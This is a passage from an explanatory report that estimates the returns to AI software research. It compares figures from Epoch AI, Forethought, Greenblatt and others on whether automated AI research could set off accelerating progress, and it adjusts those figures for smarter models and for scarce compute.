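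One growth rate cannot determine three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and narrowing it with the single observation. Their median for *r* before using the data was 1, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. Afterwards the medians were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming.

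All four medians are above one, but the intervals are wide and the starting assumptions still affect them. Erdil and colleagues assumed that steady growth was typical, and with only one observation their method tends to attribute slower progress to diminishing returns. This may be why their median for linear programming is well below the 1.51 from the shortcut. The individual exponents are even less reliable. The median λ values range from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect.

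Three of the four results are statistically indistinguishable from one, although Epoch AI writes that all four are. The exception is SAT solvers, whose 90 per cent interval of 1.28 to 6.90 lies entirely above one, but the data behind it are thin. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a summary sentence in another paper, which stated that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

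Author counts also leave out the computing power that authors used. If a field's computing power grew faster than its number of authors, total input grew faster than the author count, and the true *r* is lower than the estimate. This probably matters most for computer vision, where the period covers the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on fast chips.

Even an accurate estimate of *r* above one would mean different things in different fields. The feedback loop needs AI systems that take less compute to run, but the computer vision data measure reductions in training compute, and the reinforcement learning data measure reductions in the number of attempts a system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI therefore warns that *r* = 1 is not always the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

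### Language models, counted in papers

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, applied the same Bayesian method to language models. They measured research input by counting the papers that OpenAlex files under both natural language processing (software that handles human language) and deep learning. Their 90 per cent interval for *r* lies entirely above one, and their central estimate is higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

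Some prominent forecasts rely on this figure. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) quote central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the three fields, which puts language models at about 1.9. The policy paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after AI had taken over all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They describe the evidence as limited.

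Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that counting papers is a good way to measure research input. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Adding all computer vision papers would not fix this, since most have nothing to do with language models. A paper count also misses labs' unpublished work and the compute they use for experiments. Both have grown fast, so leaving them out makes *r* look too high.

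### Language models, measured at the labs

Their other calculation replaces papers with the staff and compute of one lab, OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to 2025. A lab's research input combines the two, and its growth is a weighted average of their growth rates:

$$g_E=s\,g_{\text{compute}}+(1-s)\,g_{\text{staff}}$$

The weight *s* should be the elasticity of research input with respect to compute. Nobody can observe this directly, so Ho and Whitfill use compute's share of the research budget as a proxy.

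#### Why a budget share can serve as a weight

Suppose a lab spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on researchers. One per cent more compute costs $0.67 million, and one per cent more researchers cost $0.33 million. If the lab has divided its budget well, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, because otherwise the lab would move money from one to the other. One per cent more compute therefore adds about twice as much research as one per cent more researchers.

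The weights must also add up to one, which holds if doubling both inputs doubles research input. Cunningham and colleagues, who give a general proof, point out that this assumption loses no generality. Research input is an index without natural units, and λ accounts for any loss from doing more research at once.

The argument depends on labs spending sensibly and being able to buy what they want. If a lab cannot get enough chips, an extra dollar of compute is worth more than an extra dollar of salary, so the true weight of compute is higher than its budget share. Cunningham and colleagues note that a lab's budget reflects what it believes about the value of each input, even when its choices are imperfect.

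#### The calculation

OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 per cent of the two combined. The figure rises to about 75 per cent when the calculation counts only research staff and includes their shares in the company and a wider set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill take the average, 0.67.

They put the growth rate of compute at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85. These are continuous growth rates, like the ln *x* column in the previous section, so compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Research input therefore grew at

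$$g_E=0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85\approx0.87+0.28=1.15$$

or about 3.2-fold a year. They take the growth rate of software efficiency as 1.1, a threefold gain each year, which gives

$$r=\frac{1.1}{1.15}\approx0.96$$

This is half the figure obtained by counting papers for the same kind of AI system. Most of the difference comes from the inputs. If software improved threefold a year, an *r* of 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew by about 80 per cent a year, while the lab's input more than tripled.

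*r* does not move far from one however compute and staff are weighted, because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates. With a compute share of 59 per cent, *r* is 0.99, and with 75 per cent it is 0.93. If only staff mattered, *r* would be 1.29, and if only compute mattered it would be 0.85.

The rate of software progress matters much more. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the rate in Ho's later survey, its growth rate is 2.3 and

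$$r=\frac{2.3}{1.15}=2.0$$

With this lab's inputs, *r* reaches the threshold of one if software improves by a factor of 3.2 a year. A threefold improvement a year implies an *r* just below one, and a fourfold improvement implies an *r* of 1.2.

The shortcut is also less risky here than it was for Stockfish. OpenAI's research input grew about five times as fast as the number of chess tests, so even if λ were as low as in chess, the gap to steady growth would halve in about a year and a half instead of eight years. None of the figures in this section has been reduced to account for scarce compute.

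### Errors in the lab's inputs

The calculation treats OpenAI as if it had invented everything it used, but its researchers also build on academic work and ideas from other companies. Ho and Whitfill think this outside research has grown more slowly than research inside the labs, so including it would lower the growth rate of input and raise *r*. If outsiders supplied a fifth of the useful effort and their work grew by 20 per cent a year, total input would grow at about 0.96 and *r* would be 1.15. The correction would be smaller if academic ideas are less useful to leading labs because nobody has tested them in large training runs.

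The staff figure counts all employees, including those in sales, law and customer support. If OpenAI hired those people faster than researchers after ChatGPT became popular, its research staff grew at a rate below 0.85 and *r* is too low, while the opposite pattern would make *r* too high. Neither error would be large, because staff have a weight of only one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two to three times a year at leading labs, and using that range gives an *r* between 0.89 and 1.00.

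Counting people also ignores differences in their productivity. Erdil and colleagues warn, about research spending in general, that a field that expands quickly may hire people less productive than those already there. Effective input would then have grown by less than headcount, and the estimate of *r* would again be too low.

The compute figure probably errs in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. The quantity of compute therefore grew faster than spending between 2022 and 2025. If the price fell by 30 per cent a year, compute would have grown at a rate of about 1.66 and *r* would be 0.79.

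Another missing input is the compute that a lab uses to run AI systems as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend on this, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth this fast matters even if the input is a small part of the budget. If it took 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that rate for a year, it would add about 0.46 to the growth rate of research input and lower *r* from 0.96 to about 0.71.

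Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their calibration because its share is unknown and probably small, and because their rate of software progress dates from 2024, before coding assistants became widespread. That is reasonable for a historical estimate, but an estimate that uses a 2026 rate of software progress also needs a 2026 measure of research input.

The assumption of constant progress probably makes *r* too low. If software progress sped up along with capabilities after April 2024, the average rate is lower than the recent one, and the correction term in the shortcut is positive. If the growth rate of efficiency doubled over two years and β is 1, the term adds 0.3, which raises *r* from 0.96 to about 1.26. With a β of 0.5, it would add 0.6.

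These errors do not cancel predictably, but most of them move *r* by 0.3 or less, whereas changing the figure for software progress from threefold to tenfold adds more than 1 to *r*. Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

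### The estimates side by side

Tadepalli also gives one of the newest estimates, 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks divided by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency here means how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, which is closer than training efficiency to the quantity that matters for the feedback loop. The model has a second condition, about how many research tasks AI can do at all, which the next section covers with the effects of automation.

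The table lists the estimates by field. Their intervals are of different kinds, and none accounts for the possibility that the law of idea production is the wrong model.

| Field and source | Input | *r* | Uncertainty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | Not given here, since it assumes λ = 1 | Little evidence that this input affects productivity |
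| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | Same data | 0.25 | Standard error 0.056 if λ is positive | Same, and no usable standard error without that condition |
| Stockfish, fitted | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | A chess program, and more tests need more compute |
| Stockfish, shortcut | Tests per day | 2.4 | None | Progress was slowing, so the method does not apply |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | One growth rate, and compute left out |
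| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | Measures attempts needed, not running cost |
| SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | Rate of progress inferred from one sentence |
| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | One growth rate over 20 years |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Papers | About 1.9 | 90% interval above one | Leaves out other fields, unpublished work and compute |
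| Language models, Ho and Whitfill's lab data | OpenAI staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.85 to 1.29 for any weights | Leaves out outside research and AI assistants |
| The same, with tenfold software progress | OpenAI staff and compute | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.7 for any weights | The tenfold rate is a judgement |
| Language models, Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute, both tripling | 1.0 | None | Rounded growth rates and unknown budget shares |
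| AI research efficiency, Tadepalli | Research inputs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | Depends on a disputed rate of efficiency progress |

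## Adjusting the estimate for research done by AI systems

Estimates of *r* from past research measure how software efficiency responded to human effort. The feedback loop also depends on how much research the better software can then do. Writing *E* = *cA* assumes that twice the efficiency supplies exactly twice the research labour, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Suppose that research labour doubles *m* times when algorithmic efficiency doubles once, so that $E=cA^{m}$. The law of idea production becomes

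$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,c^{\lambda}A^{m\lambda-\beta}$$

and growth speeds up if *m* × *r* is above one. With a historical *r* of 0.8, the loop accelerates if *m* is above 1.25. With a historical *r* of 1.6, it dies down if *m* is 0.6.

Better software can increase a lab's research labour by letting it run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, run each copy faster, or train a smarter one. Tenfold increases in number, speed and intelligence would probably affect research differently. To calculate *m*, researchers have to convert all three into one unit.

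### From cheaper models to more copies

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure software improvements in copies of an AI system. Any improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much research labour as doubling the number of copies would.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all AI research may need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

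How fast the number of copies grows depends on how fast the efficiency of running a model improves, but most measures of software progress cover the efficiency of training one. For image recognition, the two improved at nearly the same pace. OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while the price of using a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of the fall in price, so Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for both kinds of efficiency. That makes *m* about 1 when a lab uses its gains only to run more copies.

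Davidson and Thomas Houlden reach a lower figure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Under Chinchilla scaling, a training run with four times the compute trains a model about twice as large on about twice as much text. The compute needed to run a model depends on its size, not on how much text it was trained on. A fourfold gain in training efficiency may therefore reduce the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four, which puts *m* between 0.5 and 1.

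### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimate that *r* is 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the most relevant of its published figures. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year across the algorithm families in one survey, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, which they tell readers to treat with particular caution.

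They then make two upward adjustments:

- Improvements to training multiply with other improvements, such as better fine-tuning and methods that let a model produce words faster. Eth and Davidson think this could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.
- New abilities add research labour that efficiency measures miss. A lab can use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. They think this could plausibly raise *r* by another factor of two.

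Applying both upward factors in full to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 would give 5.6. Eth and Davidson's best guess is lower, about 1 to 4, which they halve to about 0.5 to 2 because compute would be fixed. Both factors are rough judgements, and without them the halved figure for computer vision would be 0.7.

With an *r* of 0.7, progress would still be fast at first. Each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before, but if the first doubling after full automation took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

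### A distribution for *r*

Davidson and Houlden quantified this reasoning five months later. Their *r* covers research labour alone, so it includes a deduction for compute that λ/β does not. Their central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.25 for β and one half for the weight of labour in research input, so λ/β is 2.4 and *r* is 1.2. The table shows how they get to 1.2 from the computer vision estimate.

| Step | Reason | Factor | Estimate after the step |
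|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision record | Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | Using a doubling of training efficiency for a better model is worth two doublings of copies | 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, better prompts and supporting software also add labour | 1.45 | 4 |
| Slower growth in experiments | Compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
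| Fixed scale of hardware | No new scales with easy gains, so efficiency doubles every 16 months and not every 9 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Harder ideas by 2030 | Software will have moved closer to its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The five adjustments nearly cancel out, with a product of about 0.86. If the only error were in the starting figure, its 90 per cent interval of 0.82 to 2.42 would become about 0.7 to 2.1 after adjustment.

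The factor of two for smarter models has the weakest support for its size. Davidson and Houlden base it on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5, giving more weight to the experiments. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final estimate to 1.02, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5.

They express their uncertainty as a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a third of the median to three times the median. In such a distribution, equal ratios are equally likely, so *r* is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. The probability that *r* is above one is

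$$\frac{\ln(3.6/1)}{\ln(3.6/0.4)}\approx0.58$$

which they round to 60 per cent. This probability describes their judgement, since no statistical procedure produced the width of the range. If the median were 1.02 and the range just as wide, the probability would be 51 per cent, and with a median of 1.5 it would be 68 per cent.

#### A jump followed by gentle acceleration

Acceleration would be slow at the median estimate of *r*, which is 1.2. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software produces *p*(1 − 1/*r*) doublings in the pace of progress, where *p* is λ multiplied by labour's weight, which comes to 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, the result is 0.05, so software has to double 20 times, about a millionfold gain, before the pace doubles. With *r* at 2.5, it takes between five and six doublings.

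Most of the extra speed in their central case therefore comes when AI takes over the research. They assume the lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Extra copies duplicate one another's work, so having 30 times as many makes progress only $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, times as fast. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so it makes progress $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, times as fast. Together the two make progress 15 times as fast.

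Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may have found the easy improvements by then. So a lab could move several times faster than before even if *r* is below one, though its progress would then slow.

#### Leaving out smarter models

Because the value of smarter models is so uncertain, they also estimate *r* for running costs alone. They lower the starting figure of 1.4 to about 1, because training gains only partly reduce running costs. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and pruning, which removes unneeded parameters from a trained model. They conclude that *r* is fairly likely to be above 1 even without smarter models.

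That comparison is too favourable because the calculation leaves out the three downward steps in the table. Applying them would cut the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so on Davidson and Houlden's own numbers, acceleration depends on AI researchers becoming smarter as well as cheaper.

### The value of smarter AI

Davidson had already debated this question online with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, before the first Forethought report came out. Greenblatt put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. He used rough figures for language models:

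- Software becomes 3 to 4 times as efficient each year.
- Research compute grows 4-fold a year.
- The number of researchers, adjusted for falling average quality, doubles each year. Raising this to a λ of 0.7 gives growth of 1.6-fold, measured as if the same researchers worked faster.
- Researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.4, compute has a weight of 0.4 in research input and labour has 0.6.

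His first calculation combined these figures incorrectly, and he accepted a correction from another participant. With software growing 3.5-fold a year, the corrected version is

$$\frac{\ln 3.5}{0.4\ln 4+0.6\ln 1.6}\times0.6\approx1.5\times0.6=0.9$$

The fraction is *r*. The final 0.6 is included because only labour grows once AI does the research. If software improves 4-fold a year, the result is 0.99. Both figures assume that *m* is 1, and both are slightly below the threshold.

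Greenblatt had worked out a value of *m* from cheaper and faster models. If a lab can produce *x* times as many words on the same chips and each copy works *s* times as fast, it runs *x*/*s* times as many copies. The research labour, discounted for duplication, is then

$$\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)^{0.7}s=x^{0.7}s^{0.3}$$

He guessed that the effort needed to double training efficiency would also cut running costs by a factor of $2^{1.25}$, and that speed would rise by the cube root of that factor, because smaller models have fewer layers to pass through in sequence. Together, these gains would double research labour almost exactly once (0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.42 ≈ 1.0). He raised the estimate to 1.1 doublings because a lab could also spend some of its effort directly on speed or quality.

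Davidson replied that *m* should be about 2, mainly because Greenblatt had undervalued smarter models. Greenblatt largely agreed and raised his probability to about 60 per cent. An *m* of 2 would double the 0.9 to 1.8. But Davidson was counting copies, while Greenblatt's unit already discounts them for duplication. If the 0.7 applies to Davidson's two doublings, *m* is 1.4 and the result is 1.26. Both results imply acceleration, but 1.26 does so by a much smaller margin.

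#### The dispute over λ

They also disagreed about λ. Davidson said he would now use about 0.4 instead of the 0.7 in his 2023 model, though he saw little evidence to settle the value. He argued that a lower λ makes acceleration slightly more likely. It reduces the estimated contribution of the human researchers added in the past, so each unit of effort seems to have achieved more. It reduces the estimated contribution of AI researchers by less, because some of their gains come from speed.

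Greenblatt objected that with a λ of 0.4, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast, which he found implausible. He found 0.4 more reasonable for smaller changes, such as going from 100 researchers to 1,000, and gave a median of about 0.55. He also suspected that he and Davidson were using λ differently, and that Davidson's λ included the limits set by compute. Davidson and Houlden later used 0.6.

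Under Greenblatt's formula, Davidson's argument that a lower λ favours acceleration holds only if most of the gains come from faster thinking or better ideas. Lowering λ to 0.4 raises the corrected calculation from 0.9 to 1.04, as Davidson expected. But it also lowers the exponent on *x*, which reduces the labour supplied by cheaper models, and *m* drops from 1 to 0.75. The product is 0.78, which is further from acceleration than the original 0.9.

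#### A later check

After the August 2025 paper, a reader asked Davidson whether more copies of an AI could stand in for smarter researchers. Davidson calculated that, under his median assumptions, training with ten times the effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) makes research four times as fast. His separate estimate was only 2.2 times. He based it on a survey in which AI researchers judged how much a lab would gain from replacing typical staff with top experts, and on Greenblatt's estimate of the effective compute needed for such an improvement.

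With *p* at 0.3, a 2.2-fold gain corresponds to an *m* of about 1.1, compared with the 2 in the table. That change alone would lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to about 0.7. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Greenblatt's estimate seems to assume that a lab uses part of the compute for more and faster copies. Both estimates also depend on people's guesses about how they or their colleagues would perform under untried conditions.

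### Measuring the loop with capability scores

Forethought's method treats an AI system that can do new kinds of work as if it were more copies of the old system. Tadepalli's model instead has a separate condition for the range of tasks that AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the conversion into copies altogether. In symbols, their condition for acceleration is

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

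Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Their product is *m*.

Cunningham and colleagues use these values:

- **Return to research.** Their rounded growth rates give an *r* of 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so adding one point multiplies capability by the same factor at every level. In Epoch's data, an extra unit of the natural logarithm of training compute raises the score by about 6.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so doubling it adds about 4.5 points.
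- **Effect of capability on research effort.** They found almost no direct evidence for this value, so they calculate how high it would have to be.

The condition becomes

$$1\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times6.5>1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\varepsilon_{R,C}>\frac{1}{6.5}\approx0.15$$

Each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

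#### A generous reading of the staff surveys

To see whether this is realistic, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain belongs to those 16 points, the effect per point is

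$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.087$$

or about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A loop strength of 1 would have needed a productivity gain of about 12 times over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff estimated their own productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, and the loop strength falls to 0.19. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with another model's score.

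However, the assumed return to research could be too low. Tenfold software progress a year implies an *r* of 2.1, which gives a loop strength of 1.18. With the fourfold figure, software progress faster than about sevenfold a year is enough for acceleration. With labour's weight at one third, even tenfold progress gives a loop strength of only 0.39. The result of 0.56 is weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold, since plausible changes to the inputs could raise or lower it.

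Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect from spending. Suppose effective AI labour is $KC^{\gamma}$, where *K* is the compute used to run AI researchers, *C* is their capability, and γ measures how much quality counts relative to quantity. If a lab divides its budget well, the effect of capability on research effort is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

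An older study of how labs can trade training compute for running compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the share would have to be about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If the share were 5 per cent, the loop strength would be at most 0.1, well below the survey figure. However, nobody outside the labs knows the share, and the estimates of γ combine results from different tasks and generations of models.

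#### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

The gain per point may have risen over the 16 points, even though it averaged 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were of little use to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent, and the loop strength would already be about 1.1.

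The spending formula leads to the same conclusion. As labs give more of their research budget to AI systems, each improvement in those systems affects more of the work. OpenAI reports a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems, which suggests that this shift is happening quickly.

The low loop strength since 2025 is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, because Cunningham and colleagues describe labs where people still do much of the research, while Davidson and Houlden describe a lab where AI does all of it.

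In a note for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain part of the model is how capability affects research, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it, because AI systems may be good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute by 45 per cent, but no improvement to it can reduce the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less where results are hard to check,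 such as designing new kinds of model.

### Objections to the law itself

All of these calculations extend the Jones law from human researchers to automated ones, and critics doubt that it still holds there.

**Limits on parallel work.** The law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research input makes progress 63 times as fast whether a lab starts with ten researchers or ten million. But some research has to happen in sequence, because one result determines the next question. If extra AI copies stopped helping beyond some number, research input would stop rising, and the growth rate would fall as $A^{-\beta}$, as it does for a fixed human staff.

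Davidson accepts that his assumption is unrealistic for literal copies. He replies that most of the "copies" in the model represent smarter systems, whose value may keep rising after more copies have stopped helping. This reply makes the model depend even more on the factor for smarter models.

**Intelligence versus number of researchers.** The reader who questioned Davidson argued that a much smarter system might make discoveries in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could make. Such a system might also easily find many ideas that people had overlooked, so the historical trend of ideas getting harder to find would not apply to it.

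Davidson answered that he converts intelligence into numbers in small steps. If raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation is worth having three times as many researchers, and this makes progress 1.5 times as fast, he assumes that the next standard deviation has the same effect, and so on, even after the equivalent number of researchers becomes absurdly large. The evidence for the first step comes from differences between people, and nobody can yet check the later steps. Davidson agreed that the gains might be larger beyond the human range, which would make his estimate of *r* too low.

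Cunningham and colleagues also think that nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough to write down the right function, but they argue that one can measure how research effort responds to a better model without knowing that function. This works for the models labs have now, but a measurement made today may not hold for much more capable systems.

**Use outside the observed range.** Eth and Davidson defend the law partly by comparing it with experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for transistors and solar panels for decades and over several factors of ten. But production volume is not research effort, and Eth and Davidson concede that some other relationship might describe AI research better. They say a mistake here is one of the more likely ways their conclusions could be overturned.

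Automation would also change research input much more abruptly than it changed in the historical data. If the number of computer vision authors grew by about 90 per cent a year, it rose roughly 600-fold over the decade that Epoch studied. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, a lab receives 900 times as much labour at once. The effect of such a jump depends on λ, but steady growth in the historical data identifies only the ratio of λ to β.

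## Correcting for scarce compute

A lab that suddenly had 900 times as much research labour would still have the same chips. Its AI researchers could read, plan and write code far faster, but most ideas for better software have to be tested by training or running a model. The supply of chips would therefore limit how much the extra labour sped up progress.

The *r* of 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and compute comes from a period when both inputs grew. In the closed loop, better software multiplies the labour but not the number of chips. How much the fixed number of chips weakens the loop depends on how easily a lab can replace compute with labour, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.

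Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, concludes that compute for experiments would probably limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. It also concludes that AI could get significantly more insight from the same chips by designing better experiments and choosing better projects. It estimates an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times.

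### If labour can partly replace compute

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

$$E=X^{s}L^{1-s}$$

Here *X* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour, and *s* is the weight of compute. If *s* is two thirds and a lab gets 1,000 times as much labour with the same compute, its research input rises only tenfold. Extra labour always helps, but each increase adds less than it would if compute grew too.

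When AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A* and *X* is constant, so research input grows as $A^{1-s}$. The law of idea production becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\;\propto\;A^{(1-s)\lambda-\beta}$$

and progress accelerates only if (1 − *s*)*r* is above one. With a compute weight of two thirds, 0.96 falls to about 0.32. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next three take about 20, 32 and 53 months.

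The same deduction divides Epoch AI's estimates from paper counts by three. Its central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. These may still be too high, because paper counts leave out compute.

The weight affects the result twice because it also determines the calculated past growth of research input. The table applies different weights to the growth rates at OpenAI.

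| Weight of compute | *r*, software improving 3x a year | After the correction | *r*, software improving 10x a year | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 1.79 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.94 | 0.48 |

If software improves threefold a year, the corrected value exceeds one only if compute's weight is below about 0.16. If it improves tenfold, the weight must be below about 0.53. Greenblatt's guess of 0.4 and the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden use are both below the tenfold limit, but the 0.59 to 0.75 implied by OpenAI's budget is above it.

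Compute's share of the budget may be a poor estimate of its weight in research. One online commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research 1.5 times, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18 times. Those guesses imply a compute weight of about 0.29 and corrected values of about 0.8 at the threefold rate and 1.7 at the tenfold rate. They also imply that Anthropic spends far too much on chips, which is possible for a company growing that fast but needs better evidence than a guess. If chips are scarce, the true weight would instead be higher than the budget share.

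Smarter models can offset part of the deduction. If each doubling of efficiency supplies *m* doublings of labour, as in the previous section, the condition becomes *m*(1 − *s*)*r* > 1. At the threefold rate of software progress, (1 − *s*)*r* is 0.32, so *m* must be above about 3.1. Davidson's value of 2 gives 0.64 at that rate and about 1.3 at the tenfold rate, so it meets the condition only at the tenfold rate.

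### If compute sets a ceiling

Cobb-Douglas assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, treats the ease of replacement as a number to estimate:

$$E=\left(sX^{\rho}+(1-s)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter ρ is at most 1. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead, which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive. When ρ is negative, they are complements, like bricks and bricklayers, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

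When labour and compute are complements, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research input. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and *E* approaches $s^{1/\rho}$ times its starting value. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, this is $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 6 times.

The table assumes equal weights and measures research input relative to its level before automation. The last column gives the *r* that a lab would need for progress to keep accelerating once its labour had grown 1,000-fold.

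| ρ | σ | Input with 10x labour | Input with 1,000x labour | Ceiling | *r* needed at 1,000x labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
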